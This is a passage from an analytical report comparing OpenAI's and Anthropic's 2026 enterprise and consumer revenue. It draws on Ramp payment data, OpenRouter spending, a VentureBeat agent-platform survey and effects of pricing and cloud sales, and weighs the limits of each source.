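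Consumer revenue is easier to check because Friar said that OpenAI had more than 100 million subscribers. If about $250 million of the quarter's $5.1 billion came from advertising, which was approaching a rate of $1 billion a year, the rest works out to about $16 a month per subscriber. That is reasonable for a product that normally costs $20 a month and has a cheaper plan.

Even after doubling, OpenAI's business revenue was much smaller than Anthropic's. If businesses still supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, the share Dario Amodei gave in February, they paid Anthropic about $13.6 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times what they paid OpenAI. The difference in accounting would narrow that gap only slightly.

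### Card payments, developers' spending and a survey

*OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) explained that neither company published its accounts until the autumn, so analysts used spending data from other firms. The most widely quoted data came from Ramp, which provides company cards and pays invoices for American businesses. Ramp found that 43.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Anthropic had taken the lead in May, with 41% to OpenAI's 39%.

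Ramp counts a business as an AI company's customer if it makes any payment to that company during the month, however small. Suppose the furniture retailer from the earlier examples puts three Claude accounts on a Ramp card and spends $200,000 on OpenAI's models through Azure. The Azure payment goes to Microsoft, so Ramp would count the retailer as an Anthropic customer and miss its much larger spending on OpenAI's models. Ramp also misses free tools and the accounts that employees pay for themselves. Technology companies are overrepresented among the businesses that use Ramp, and many of the largest companies manage their spending through other providers.

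Many businesses pay both companies. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for some AI product in September. In August, the shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 83.6%. If the overall figure was similar that month, at least about 28% of all businesses must have paid both, or about half of those that paid for any AI. OpenAI can therefore gain spending from a company without Anthropic losing a customer.

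Headlines about Ramp's data sometimes blurred the difference between having more customers and growing faster. Сизов (2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch article, is titled *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* ("OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic among business users"), but its figures show Anthropic leading in July, with almost 44% to OpenAI's almost 40%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had found that OpenAI was growing faster among Ramp's customers in the third quarter. Ramp did not release the amounts those customers spent.

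OpenAI's clearest lead was in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In the week of 7 September, developers using it spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Marshall (2026) pointed out in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that large companies often buy models through their own contracts or a cloud supplier rather than through OpenRouter. More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States.

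Developers can also switch models easily on OpenRouter, so its figures show early shifts in preference but may exaggerate how fast the whole market moves. Amazon began selling GPT-6 Astra that same week, and some of the spending may have come from developers trying it out. A Ramp chart showed Astra passing Claude Fable, Anthropic's most expensive type of model, in the same month. But the chart compares only one model from each company, and a business that stops using Fable may move to a cheaper Claude model.

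In its August survey, VentureBeat asked 169 qualified respondents from organisations with at least 100 employees what their companies build agents on. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's Agents SDK or its Responses API, 52 (69%) named OpenAI as their primary platform for coordinating agents. Of the 45 that used Anthropic's Claude Platform and Agent Skills, 17 (38%) named Anthropic. Companies that used both vendors' tools are counted in both groups.

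Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a gap. If samples of this size were random, the true share would probably be between 59% and 80% for OpenAI and between 24% and 52% for Anthropic. But VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, and in August they came mostly from medium-sized companies outside the technology industry. That sample may have favoured OpenAI, because technology companies were among Anthropic's best customers thanks to Claude Code.

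VentureBeat's results also changed too quickly to show a trend. Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July, and OpenAI in August. Large companies cannot rebuild their agents on a different platform every month, so most of the movement must come from changes in who answered the survey. The survey is more useful for distinguishing between using a platform and depending on it, which Ramp's and OpenRouter's data cannot do.

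Anthropic did better relative to its current users when VentureBeat asked companies about the next 12 months. Thirty-six were considering Anthropic and 45 already used it, compared with 41 and 75 for OpenAI. Marshall read this as a fuller pipeline for Anthropic, but the answers may not all represent new customers because the question covered platforms that companies might adopt, add or replace.

Ramp's later figures suggest that the whole market was growing more slowly by the autumn. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported on 11 November that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% from September to a new peak in October. At that pace, spending would grow 22% in a year, while OpenAI's year-end forecast requires growth of about 12% a month. To meet it, OpenAI would have to take spending from competitors or grow much faster among customers outside Ramp's data,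 such as very large companies and consumers.

### New models and lower prices

OpenAI's recovery began when it launched the GPT-5.6 generation of models at the start of the summer, and it told investors that growth had picked up since July. Kharazian wrote in August that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was really good and that developers were increasingly choosing it. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also credited newer models, along with products for businesses. The 20% rise in July revenue came within weeks of the launch, which supports this explanation.

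OpenAI cut its prices at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Friar told shareholders that businesses now cared about the "cost per unit of intelligence" and would no longer let staff run up unlimited bills. She pointed to price cuts across OpenAI's models and to a new model that was 54% more efficient at agentic coding. CBINEWS reported that some companies were also moving work to cheap Chinese models.

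A price cut raises revenue only if usage grows enough to offset it. If OpenAI had lowered its average price by 20% in a month when revenue rose 20%, its customers would have used 50% more. Revenue growth therefore probably understates how much more work businesses were giving OpenAI's models. Kharazian (2026) warned in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheaper and more efficient models threatened revenue growth at both companies.

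According to Anthropic's filing, lower prices on new model versions and discounts in customers' contracts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without that loss, its revenue would have risen by about 52% instead of 47%. Lower prices therefore explain little of the slowdown from 144% in the second quarter, unless OpenAI's price cuts also took work away from Anthropic, which the $600 million does not include. The larger revenue base does not fully explain the slowdown either, because Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

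The companies also competed over discounts. Both offer them, but Anthropic was strict with customers who had used up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. If the furniture retailer bought a year's worth of Claude tokens at a discount, ran out in September, and couldn't get the same terms for the remaining months, it would have a good reason to try some of the work on GPT. Many businesses already pay both suppliers, so the change may require little new purchasing.

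A lower token price does not always make a job cheaper. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, argued that Anthropic's best model could cost less per task because users did not have to repeat requests or check as much by hand, according to 赵. If a retailer pays $1 for each answer from a model that is always right and 60 cents for each answer from one that is right half the time, the second model costs $1.20 per correct answer, even before the retailer pays anyone to find the mistakes. The more expensive model's advantage shrinks as cheaper models become more accurate.

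### Data retention, coding tools and cloud sales

Kharazian blamed Ramp customers' disappointment with Claude Fable 5 on its price and on data-retention rules that he attributed to regulators. Anthropic had warned Fable users that it had to keep their data for 30 days. A bank or law firm that promises clients not to leave their documents with suppliers might reject the model for that reason alone.

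TechCrunch said this explanation might be too simple because Fable was an expensive model meant for narrower uses than an ordinary chatbot. No published figure shows how many customers left or stayed away because of the rules. If the rules applied only to Fable, a cautious customer could have chosen another Claude model. The retention rules may have slowed Fable's adoption without reducing Anthropic's total revenue much.

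Coding tools explain Anthropic's rise better than OpenAI's recovery. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, attributed the second-quarter results to the success of Claude Code, especially with companies, and to slower growth at ChatGPT. Menlo had given the same explanation for Anthropic's earlier gains. By November, however, Friar also put coding first among the sources of OpenAI's business growth. The effects of better models and better coding tools are difficult to separate, because a tool such as Codex is only as useful as the model that writes the code.

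Friar instead thought Anthropic's success showed the value of selling through several cloud companies. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had largely prevented it from doing so until April, and she expected such sales to become an important source of growth in 2027. Anthropic's experience supports her, since cloud partners supplied half of its revenue in 2025. Without them, Anthropic would still have led OpenAI, but by less. If it had lost every sale through a cloud partner in the second quarter, and those sales were still half of its revenue, it would have earned about $5.8 billion against OpenAI's $6.7 billion, but some of those customers would presumably have bought directly from Anthropic instead.

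### Frontier's part in the recovery

None of the explanations for OpenAI's growth mentions Frontier. Bloomberg credited new models, price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Friar cited coding, cybersecurity products and Dots, which she described as assistants for businesses, though OpenAI also sells them to individuals. The "enterprise products" in The Information's report and the agents in Bloomberg's could include Frontier, but they could equally mean Codex or ChatGPT Work.

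The timing doesn't suggest that Frontier had a large direct effect either. OpenAI launched it in February, and by the estimate above, the company's business revenue hardly grew in the following quarter. That quarter isn't a fair test, since few customers had access to Frontier and it takes months to install. But when business revenue doubled in the summer, models and prices had just changed for every customer, and those changes are the more likely cause.

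OpenAI's business revenue rose by about $2.45 billion in the third quarter. Frontier would have supplied a tenth of that increase if 100 companies had each paid about $2.5 million more for it than in the previous quarter. Some large companies could spend that much, but OpenAI has not reported any such sales. Frontier could also add revenue indirectly, because the agents companies manage with it use tokens, which OpenAI might count as ordinary model sales.

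Most of the executives who had shaped or sold Frontier had left by the end of the summer. Denise Dresser left in August after eight months, the same week Brad Lightcap announced his departure. Fidji Simo had already left. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Dresser for building the foundation of the business side and praised her replacement, Dali Rajic. The recovery had begun in July, so the new leadership cannot have caused it.

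VentureBeat's survey offers some evidence of demand for a product like Frontier. In it, 26% of respondents expected their main control plane for agents to be a service managed by a model provider by the end of 2026, and 33% expected to combine such a service with outside software. Their most common worry about giving control to a model provider was inflexibility across models and tools (28%), while 16% chose lock-in. But the OpenAI products in VentureBeat's comparison were the Agents SDK and the Responses API, which developers can use without buying Frontier.
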